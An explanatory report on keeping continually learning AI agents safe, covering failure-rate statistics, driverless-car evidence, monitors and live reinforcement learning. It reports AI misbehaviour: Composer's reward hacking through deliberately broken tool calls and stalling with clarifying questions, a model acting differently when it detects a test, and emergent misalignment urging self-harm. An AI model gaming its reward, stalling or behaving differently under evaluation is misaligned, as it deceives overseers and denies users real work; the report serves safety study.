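# Safe continual learning for deployed AI agents: detecting and preventing rare safety failures before granting more autonomy

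## The execution loop, and agents that keep learning after release

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other programs. Companies use agents for programming, customer support and maintaining computer systems. Many agents keep changing after release. They keep notes from one job to the next, build up libraries of procedures and, in a few products, receive new weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) every few hours. Meanwhile, people individually approve fewer of the agents' actions. Safe continual learning is the problem of letting agents keep changing and work with less supervision without causing serious harm. It involves judging whether a changing agent fails rarely enough to be supervised less, and finding and correcting the failures that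 remain.

The language model only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, does the rest. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, this software puts relevant stored information into the model's context (the text the model processes at a given step), executes the actions the model writes out, and manages the experience that comes back.

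### One pass of the execution loop

As a hypothetical example, an agent maintains a company's databases. It does 10,000 tasks a day, such as rebuilding indexes, archiving old records and freeing disk space. In 500 of those tasks, one action is irreversible, meaning that undoing its effects is impossible or would take too much time or money. The clearest example is deleting a table that has no backup. A person approves each irreversible action. The agent keeps notes, and once a week its developer trains new weights on its recent work and installs them.

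Suppose an alert arrives that a disk is almost full. The scaffold gathers the standing instructions, the alert, the agent's notes and the results of earlier commands into the model's context. The model then proposes deleting a temporary table that nothing has read for 60 days. A guardrail, a component outside the acting model that allows, blocks or escalates its actions, detects the delete command and escalates it to an engineer. After she approves, the scaffold runs the command with the agent's credentials, then checks that the space is free and that no application has started to report errors. It adds the results to the context and begins the next pass. This cycle of proposing, approving, acting and checking is the execution loop. The whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions on one task is a trajectory.

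People can hand over the four parts separately, and each handover has a different drawback. When the model proposes the actions, the engineer can judge the deletion it suggests but no longer sees the options it passed over, such as compressing the table. To let the agent act, people give it credentials instead of copying its commands into a terminal by hand, and what those credentials permit determines the most damage one bad step can do.

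Human approval is hard to sustain at this volume. If one engineer handled all 500 requests in an eight-hour shift, she would have about 58 seconds for each. Usage data can show whether reviewers still catch any problems at that pace. But if the agent no longer needs her approval and no guardrail replaces it, nothing outside the agent can prevent a bad deletion.

Handing the checking step to an agent that learns is riskier than it looks. If the agent irreversibly deletes a table, a later check can't save that table, though it can prevent more deletions of the same kind. The agent also tends to learn from the check's result. If it wrongly concludes that a table is unused, deletes it and records the job as a success, the error can enter its notes or later training data as something to repeat.

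Some commercial products already leave much of this to the agent. *The AI Landscape* (2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, that pursue a user's goals across more than 4,000 connected apps between conversations. The user sets a goal and comes back later, so many passes of the loop presumably run with nobody watching.

### Three levels of continual learning

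Continual learning is lasting change in an agent's behaviour that comes from experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into three levels by where the system stores what it has learned.

In-context learning stays within the current session. The database agent finds out in the morning that one server reports times in the wrong time zone, corrects for it all day, and forgets it when the session ends. Any long conversation with ChatGPT works like this. This learning barely counts as lasting, but an agent can take many irreversible actions in a single session.

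In storage-based learning, the agent writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. Chatbots that remember a user from last month and coding agents with saved "skills" both do this. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives the instructions by which a model turns a finished trajectory into memory items. After a success, the model must first work out why the attempt succeeded. It then writes at most three items, each with a title, a description of when and when not to use it, and one to three sentences of advice. It must prefer concrete procedures to abstract principles and leave out task-specific names and literal values. From the disk job, the database agent might keep a rule that temporary tables are safe to delete once nothing has read them for 60 days. Leaving out the names makes the rule useful on other servers, but it also removes the information that the rule came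 from one server, where it happened to hold.

Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, usually the weights. Google's Titans architecture is a research-scale example. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that Titans runs a small memory module beside a larger model; the module updates its own weights in real time when something surprising happens, while the larger model stays frozen. The company Engram makes a bolder claim, "Our models are always training", but the source is an interview with its own people, *Memory and Continual Learning*, on the site of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

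Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only changes to the weights as learning and treats memory as looking things up. Separating the two makes sense because deleting a harmful document is easy, while no known method reliably removes one harmful pattern from a set of weights. A developer who has saved earlier weights can restore them, but this also discards anything useful the agent has learned since. For judging safety, the wider definition that includes memory still seems better, because a bad note can lead an agent to the same harmful action as bad weights, such as deleting a database table.

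Pacchiardi and colleagues are also stricter in that they exclude fine-tuning started by a user and ordinary new releases from a provider, since neither adapts to experience continuously and autonomously. The database agent's weekly weight updates are a borderline case. They count as learning because they come from the agent's own work, on a schedule, and nobody decides each time what it should learn.

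Real systems mix the levels. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes two examples. AgentEvolver updates its weights by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outcomes) and also stores selected trajectories. SKILL0 first collects skills in a library, then trains some of them into the weights. A habit can therefore start as a readable note and later be trained into the weights, where an engineer can't read it.

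Altogether, five parts of an agent can change:

| Part | What it is | A possible change in the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's numerical parameters | This week's training makes it readier to delete |
| Context | The text the model processes at one step | An error message from an hour ago alters its next command |
| Memory | Notes, skills and other stored records | It saves the 60-day rule |
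| Scaffold | The software that builds the context and runs the actions | A new routine shortens long logs and drops the warnings |
| Tools | The programs and permissions the agent can use | A new script deletes tables in batches |

Guardrails can also change, through changes made from outside the acting model. A version is one fixed combination of weights, memory, instructions, tools and guardrails, so the database agent becomes a new version every time it saves a note. This may happen hundreds of times between weight updates.

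### Must the learning reach the weights?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks continual learning must change an agent's weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of saxophone students, each of whom plays once and leaves written notes for the next. He argues that however long the line, no set of notes would let a complete beginner play well on the first try, and that agents that write files from session to session face the same limit. In an earlier essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he also argues that not learning from use is wasteful, because 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into serving users and the models learn almost nothing from it, even though real use reveals their mistakes. He acknowledges there that the weights could stay as they are if six months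 on the job fitted into the context.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is close to that opposing view. He told Patel in February 2026 that in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "a little weaker and a little short term", and that a million tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one) can amount to days of human learning. He said this might be enough, together with ordinary training, for most of what people expect from AI. He also saw a "good chance" that continual learning by a single model would be solved within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted, according to Transformer, that continual learning would get solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, which has less than three months left.

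*Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches how an agent might learn without weight updates, using long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe that the field largely takes a similar approach, treating continual learning as a problem of managing context.

*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents Continual Learning Bench, which includes a task similar to the database agent's. Agents repeatedly query an unfamiliar database and have to adapt when its structure changes. The paper reports failures of memory management and of plasticity (the ability to keep learning), which is evidence against the idea that notes are already enough. These results don't show that weight updates would work better, since methods that use them are left to future work.

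This dispute matters less for safety than it might seem, because even an agent that only keeps notes behaves differently in week six from the version tested before release.

### Long-tail failures

A long-tail failure is a harmful action so rare, or so dependent on unusual circumstances, that ordinary testing is unlikely to show it. The 60-day rule leads to one. Nearly every temporary table that nothing has read for two months is no longer needed, but one of them feeds a report that the finance department runs each quarter. The rule works on hundreds of tables, and the engineer comes to trust it before the agent deletes the table that the report needs.

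Scale turns rare failures into regular ones. Suppose each irreversible action goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. One action goes right with probability 1 − p, and n actions all go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance of a failure per irreversible action, is 1 in 10,000. An agent that takes 500 such actions a day has about a 5% chance of at least one failure in a day and about a 78% chance in a month (15,000 actions). Over a year, the company should expect around 18 failures.

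The same formula applies to tests. A trial run of 500 irreversible actions has only that 5% chance of exposing the problem, so a developer with an agent this dangerous would see a perfect score about 19 times out of 20. (Establishing a low rate takes far more clean trials than that.)

In practice, the risk varies from table to table instead of staying at 1 in 10,000 for every deletion, as in the formula. It is almost nil for most tables and almost certain for the finance table. If forty servers hold similar tables and the agent applies its rule to all of them, the company can lose forty tables in one night after months without an incident. A long clean record is weak evidence against this kind of failure if the circumstance that triggers it has never come up.

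The failure rate p also changes as the agent learns. If one weekly release raised p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure during that week's 3,500 irreversible actions would rise from about 30% to about 97%.

### Testing that assumes a fixed system

Most safety testing measures the agent once, before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that much depends on the freeze. An evaluator's findings apply to the users' model only because it is the same model the evaluator tested.

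Pacchiardi and colleagues state the assumption precisely. Let z be the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its memories and the current session's history, and let x be a request. The probability of each possible output depends on both z and x. In a frozen system z stays at its starting value z₀, so only x matters, and a test result from March still holds in June. Once z changes, the same request can produce different behaviour. Identical copies come to behave differently because they meet different users and tasks. The agent's own actions also affect what it meets next, as when the database agent learns from databases it has reorganised. The resulting change in capabilities and tendencies over many sessions is the system's behavioural trajectory, which Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying in sandboxes before release.

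A well-behaved agent might become unsafe without anyone attacking it. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request. Most of these users have legitimate requests, so a model that learns from user satisfaction learns to comply when a user objects, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The database agent could also become less cautious, because an engineer who approves 499 out of 500 deletions gives it many examples in which deleting was right.

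These are thought experiments, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The evidence is direct for in-context learning, where Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work showing that long sessions weaken current models' guardrails enough for users to break them. For storage and weights, they reason mainly from one-off training. Fine-tuning on specific bad behaviours has made models misbehave much more broadly, and rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made one model mention goblins more often. So training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. How quickly an agent's ordinary work would do the same is an open question.

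The protections that run after release also depend on the freeze. A monitor watches an agent's actions or trajectories for signs of harm and can raise an alarm or pause the work. Its thresholds come from tests on the released version. As the agent changes, the monitor may raise alarms over situations the agent has since learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that didn't exist when the developer set up the monitor. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a research conference, points out that many alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, also assume a single static base model. Once the agent has changed, its documentation describes a model that no longer exists, a single audit is out of date, and after an accident it is hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning was at fault.

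Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed reinforcement-learning agents should never stop adapting, because the world changes even when the agent doesn't. If developers prevented a database agent from learning after release, it would keep working from outdated table structures and could delete the wrong data.

Retesting after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. The database agent is an easier case because its developer can test each week's weights, though not every note in between. Patel suggests that if governments want to check AI providers, monthly or quarterly inspections make more sense than one examination before release. In a quarter, this agent would go through thirteen sets of weights and take about 45,000 irreversible actions. At a failure rate of 1 in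 10,000, four or five of those actions would do harm.

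## Setting a tolerable failure rate and the evidence it requires

Before a company stops approving the database agent's deletions one by one, it has to decide how much harm of each kind it can accept. Four or five harmful deletions a quarter might be tolerable if they destroy old log files, but ruinous if they destroy customer records. The company can then work out how long the agent must run without a failure to show that it stays within each limit. For serious harms, this is often far longer than one version of the agent stays in use.

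### From a list of harms to a tolerable rate

The company starts by listing the harmful outcomes. For the database agent, these include slow queries during an index rebuild, an outage, data loss that a backup can restore, and permanent data loss. The list should include harms that nobody records yet, because any harm left off it won't be counted.

Next, the company groups the outcomes by how severe they are and whether anyone can undo them. In its published crash data, the driverless taxi company Waymo uses the group "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths. If it counted serious injuries alone, a change that turned some of them into deaths would look like an improvement. The database company should likewise use groups such as "an outage or worse".

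Each group then needs a tolerable failure rate, which can't be derived from any statistical method. Human performance is a natural reference point, but it isn't enough to set that rate. Waymo treats having fewer crashes than human drivers as separate from being safe enough. It judges whether its system is safe enough before each release through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

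The rate also needs a unit. The agent performs 10,000 tasks a day, of which 500 include an irreversible action. A limit of 1 bad deletion per 10,000 irreversible actions therefore allows one every 20 days, while a limit of 1 per 10,000 tasks allows one every day. Actions are usually the best unit for deletions. Sessions are better when a mistaken belief formed early can spoil everything the agent does for the rest of the session.

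A comparison with people has to use the same unit on both sides. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver was in a crash after 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash in 200 miles.

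### How many clean actions a rate requires

Let p again be the chance that one irreversible action fails. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set the probability of n clean actions in a row to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n actions without a failure, the rule of three lets the company say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 3/n. An agent with a higher rate would complete n actions without a failure less than 5% of the time, but this does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent is safe.

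To show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the database agent must complete 30,000 irreversible actions without a failure, which takes 60 days. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of passing this test.

When failures do occur, the bound comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen in a large number of attempts. If the expected number of failures is μ = np, the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−μ) μᵏ/k!. If k failures occur, the upper bound on μ is the value at which k or fewer failures would be only 5% likely. For one failure, solving e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.05 gives a bound of about 4.7.

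| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Days needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 95 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 126 |

So a bad deletion on day 59 extends the trial to day 95, provided the agent stays the same. In practice the company would want to fix the cause, and the corrected agent is a new version with no record of its own. The company also has to choose the trial's length in advance. If it wants to check the results every morning and stop when they seem good enough, it needs the sequential tests covered in "Testing and releasing each update".

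When a limit is a number of failures per period, the volume of work cancels out: showing fewer than one failure in a period takes three clean periods. With some invented limits, the database agent would need these trials:

| Harm | Tolerable frequency | Equivalent rate | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow queries or worse | 10 a day | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks, about 7 hours |
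| An outage or worse | 1 a week | 1 in 70,000 tasks | 210,000 tasks, 21 days |
| Any permanent loss of data | 1 every 20 days | 1 in 10,000 irreversible actions | 30,000 actions, 60 days |
| Permanent loss of essential records | 1 a year | 1 in 182,500 irreversible actions | 547,500 actions, 3 years |

Few companies will wait three years, least of all with an agent whose weights change every week.

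### What driverless cars have shown

Much of this argument comes from the debate over driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

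That is the best case. Showing that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than human drivers' would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same fleet. This calculation also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies.

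The amount of evidence required also depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the database agent's 60 days would fall to 14, but an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

They also describe how developers count failures during supervised tests. When the human operator takes over, the developers work out afterwards what the car would have done without her. The database company should likewise count every harmful deletion the agent proposes, including those the engineer stops, because otherwise the failure rate would reflect the engineer and the agent together.

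Ten years later, driverless cars have supplied part of the missing evidence. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than people would have had on the same roads, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three crashes give a Poisson upper bound of about 7.8, or 0.03 per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

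Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths.

Independent researchers broadly agree with Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate crash rates for other operators because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Similarly, outsiders cannot calculate the accident rate of an AI company's agents if the company publishes their accidents but not the number of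 actions they took.

Waymo gathered most of its evidence while carrying passengers, so the public shared the risk. The evidence also combines miles from many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the miles into smaller portions would weaken the statistics, and it relies on its safety case to judge each new release.

### What remains after a weekly update

The agent takes only 3,500 irreversible actions with each week's weights, so a week without failures shows that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,170. At that rate, the agent would still make about 156 bad deletions a year.

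Counting each saved note as a new version makes the problem worse. At 100 notes a week, the average version takes 35 irreversible actions. If none of them goes wrong, the company can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 8%. It therefore has to use evidence from earlier versions. There are several ways to do this, and each depends on an assumption about what the update changed.

**Pooling.** The simplest way is to add up the actions of successive versions. Nine weeks without a failure contain 31,500 irreversible actions and bound the average failure rate of the nine versions at about 1 in 10,500. That bound allows three expected failures in total, and all three could belong to the newest version, whose own rate could then be as high as 1 in 1,170. Pooling therefore gives a tighter bound on the newest version only if that version is no worse than its predecessors were on average.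 This assumption fails if the agent grows less cautious as it learns.

**Bayesian priors.** A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how likely each failure rate seemed before the trial, and updates it with the results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, defends this approach against Kalra and Paddock's. It argues that starting from the miles driven and nothing else is unrealistic, because cars are built with precautions that justify some confidence in them. It concedes, however, that confidence after a safe trial depends heavily on confidence before it.

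Suppose tests have made the database engineers 90% confident that the agent's rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and they have no view on the remaining 10%. A cautious analyst assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst cases of this kind for the probability that software will go on working without failure. To judge whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the least favourable choice puts the doubtful 10% just above that limit, where a clean record does least to rule it out, and the other 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. After n clean actions, the engineers' confidence is then

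0.9e^(−n/100,000) / (0.9e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1e^(−n/10,000))

A week without failures raises the engineers' confidence from 90% to only 92.5%. It reaches 95% after about 17 days, far fewer than 60. But engineers who started at 50% would need 65 days, so most of the reduction comes from the prior. That prior must also describe this week's version. If the tests used last month's weights, the engineers are again pooling evidence from different versions. And if the tests could never have revealed the table that the finance department needs each quarter, they don't justify any confidence about that table.

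**Limits on change.** The company could also limit how much each version may differ from the last. If two versions propose different irreversible actions in at most a share d of cases, the new failure rate can exceed the old one by at most d. Suppose the company first froze the agent for 60 days and showed that its failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. If each update may change at most 1 decision in 10,000, the bound after one update is 1 in 5,000. The allowances add up, so after ten updates the bound is about 1 in 900.

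This assumption is the easiest to check, because engineers can give both versions 30,000 recorded situations and compare their proposals without deleting anything. But an agent that learned something useful will probably differ from the old version more often than once in 10,000 situations. If it differs in 1% of cases, the company could run the old version alongside it and have a person approve the five deletions a day on which they disagree.

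The limit has to apply to behaviour, because a small change in the weights may cause a large change in what the agent does. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that tiny differences in a learning system's state might grow exponentially. They add that the system could settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and that tests that end in one pattern give no information about the others. How often this happens in real agents is unknown. The recorded situations must also resemble future ones, because two versions that act the same on every recorded table may still differ on a new one.

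### Why the real rate may be worse

All these calculations treat each action as an independent test, but failures can come in clusters. If the agent applies each decision to forty similar servers at once, 30,000 deletions amount to 750 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative Bayesian approach to this kind of dependence.

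Copies of one piece of software share its faults. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down at a flooded road without stopping. According to Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. A fleet of that size collects miles quickly, but miles driven on dry roads don't test for this defect.

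Changes in the agent's work cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent completed a 60-day trial without failures, but only 1% of its deletions, 300 in total, involved an unfamiliar type of database. That bounds its failure rate on those databases at only 1 in 100. If the company buys a competitor and such databases grow to 20% of the work, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 500 without any change in the agent.

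Early data from a new setting can be too limited to show whether a system reduces rare failures. Waymo calculated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious injury or death over the distance of its first 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta. A driver no better than average would therefore have had a 30% chance of avoiding any such crash. The same distance was enough to show a significant reduction in injury crashes, which are more common.

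Harm that nobody notices also makes a record look clean. If the company detects only a third of bad deletions, the bound is three times too low, and the 60-day trial should last 180 days. Harm noticed only after the trial has the same effect. The finance department needs its table once a quarter, so a 60-day trial could end before anyone complains that the table is gone.

Crash statistics could not show that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses, because these violations are not crashes. In October 2025 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after one of the cars drove past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. The fleet had by then driven more than 100 million miles, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. A school district in Austin eventually documented 19 violations.

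Waymo updated the software and recalled more than 3,000 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, and that the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. A company that restarts its failure count after a fix needs to know that it would detect the same failure if it happened again.

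### Equal averages, different tails

A failure rate measures how often harmful events occur, but not how large they are. Average loss takes size into account, but it can hide a rare disaster. Suppose two agents each work for 100 weeks. Agent A loses $10,000 in ten of those weeks, and Agent B loses $100,000 in one. Both lose $1,000 a week on average, but B's single bad week could put a small company out of business.

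Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the average loss in the worst cases only. At the 95% level, it is the average over the worst 5% of weeks. In general, let q(u) be the loss that a share u of weeks do not exceed. Then

CVaR at level α = (1/(1 − α)) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1

Spectral risk is more general. It multiplies each q(u) by a weight that never falls as the losses get larger:

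spectral risk = ∫ σ(u) q(u) du

The weights σ(u) cannot be negative and must add up to 1 over the whole range. Equal weights everywhere give the ordinary average. If the weights are zero below α and equal above it, the result is CVaR. Rising weights above α make the very worst outcomes count most. In the last row of the table, the five worst weeks have weights 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, with the largest for the worst week.

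| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| CVaR at 95% (worst five weeks) | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| CVaR at 99% (worst week) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Spectral risk, worst five weeks with rising weights | $10,000 | about $33,300 |

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls agents while they work. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, scores how unsafe each one is, and calculates the spectral risk, a weighted average of the worst scores. If the result exceeds what remains of a safety budget for the whole task, the system rejects the step and tries another.

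With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, replacing the tail measure with an ordinary average raised the success rate of malicious instructions inserted into the user's request from 48% for the full system to 78%. This supports measuring the tail, though 48% is still a high failure rate. The experiment also tested deliberate attacks, which may differ from the rare accidents of ordinary work.

Neither measure reduces the amount of evidence a company needs. If Agent B has a 1% chance each week of having its bad week, it has a 59% chance of going a full year without one, and a CVaR calculated from that year would be zero. Extreme-value forecasts, explained in "Searching for rare failures before release", are an attempt to estimate the missing tail from milder cases. Without such a forecast, the company has to choose a figure for a loss it has never seen and use it to decide which deletions no longer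 need a person's approval.

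## Updating the weights from use without losing safe behaviour

A clean safety record for one version of an agent is evidence about the next version only if the update didn't make the agent less safe. Engineers can't read a change in the weights the way they can read a written note, so they have to judge the update by the data and rewards that produced it and by testing the updated agent.

An update can make an agent less safe by reinforcing unsafe behaviour that a flawed reward favours, by changing its behaviour in situations the training examples didn't cover, or by overwriting its earlier safety training.

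### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on the reactions of the people who use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026; RL is reinforcement learning). One cycle goes as follows:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
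2. Data pipelines turn the responses into rewards. Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes to users' code.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new weights through its test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse. One suite, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own coding sessions, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).
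5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new weights, and users' responses to them feed the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because reinforcement learning works best "on-policy", meaning that the model trains on data it produced itself. Older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users an updated Composer 1.5 and others the previous version. With the update, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. But none of these figures would change if the agent left a security hole that nobody noticed.

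A five-hour cycle also leaves little time to gather evidence about rare failures. If the database agent received new weights that often, each version would take about 104 irreversible actions before being replaced. By the rule of three, 104 actions without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3%.

### How Composer cheated

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

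Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. A model can learn this without understanding its training. Penalties make other kinds of failed attempt less likely, so attempts with broken calls, which are never penalized, become relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken tool calls as negative examples.

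In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but this reward didn't penalize excessive questions, so without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

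The database agent could pick up similar habits. If its developer leaves every task that ends in an error out of training, the agent can learn to end difficult tasks in errors. If the developer penalises only bad deletions, the agent can stop freeing disk space.

### What users notice and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users react when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

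Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and behaves differently. Training on real use avoids that problem.

However, Jackson and colleagues make their argument only for rewards that truly capture what users want, and in both of their cases the reward didn't. They also say that monitoring, not user complaints, revealed the excess clarifying questions. Monitoring can expose cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this and similar tricks with monitoring agents.

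Users also have to notice a harm soon enough. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But suppose the database agent follows its 60-day rule and deletes the finance department's quarterly table. For about a month, the deletion looks like a success. By the time finance complains, the agent has gone through four more weekly updates, each of which may have rewarded similar deletions. On Cursor's schedule, it would have gone through about 150. Some harms never affect the user, such as a leak of customers' data through code the programmer was happy with.

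Even if users reported every failure, training could still make rare failures more common, because it follows the average reward. Suppose that skipping a safety check saves time and earns an extra 0.01 of reward in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. In the remaining case, the agent destroys a table and loses 1. The average effect on the reward is

0.9999 × 0.01 − 0.0001 × 1 ≈ +0.0099

so the agent learns to skip the check. To discourage it, the developer would need a penalty of about 100, or 10,000 times the benefit. With a penalty that large, one mistaken complaint could distort a whole update.

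User feedback can also reward bad behaviour directly, as in the sycophantic update to GPT-4o described in "Testing and releasing each update".

### A rewarded habit that spread

Training can spread a habit beyond the situations in which the developer rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI measured these increases in November 2025, after users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone, but did not find them alarming.

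The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that it was most common among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it.

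OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The model mentioned goblins more often because some rewarded answers mentioned them, and developers then used some of its answers as examples for further training. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and picked up the habit anyway, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

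A habit of mentioning goblins does little harm and is easy to measure, but OpenAI still took about four months to fix it after the first clear sign. The database agent would go through about 17 sets of weights in that time. People noticed the habit because the word was odd, not because a test score dropped. It would be much harder to notice that the database agent had become slightly more likely to delete tables.

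### From a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is a more dangerous kind of spread, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose, didn't change in this way. The intent implied by the examples apparently made the difference.

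*Follow the Gradient* summarises Wang and colleagues' explanation of why a model would learn more than the examples require. They argue that training finds general misalignment more easily than misalignment limited to one task. The general solution fits the examples with less error, is more stable and was more influential in the model's original training data.

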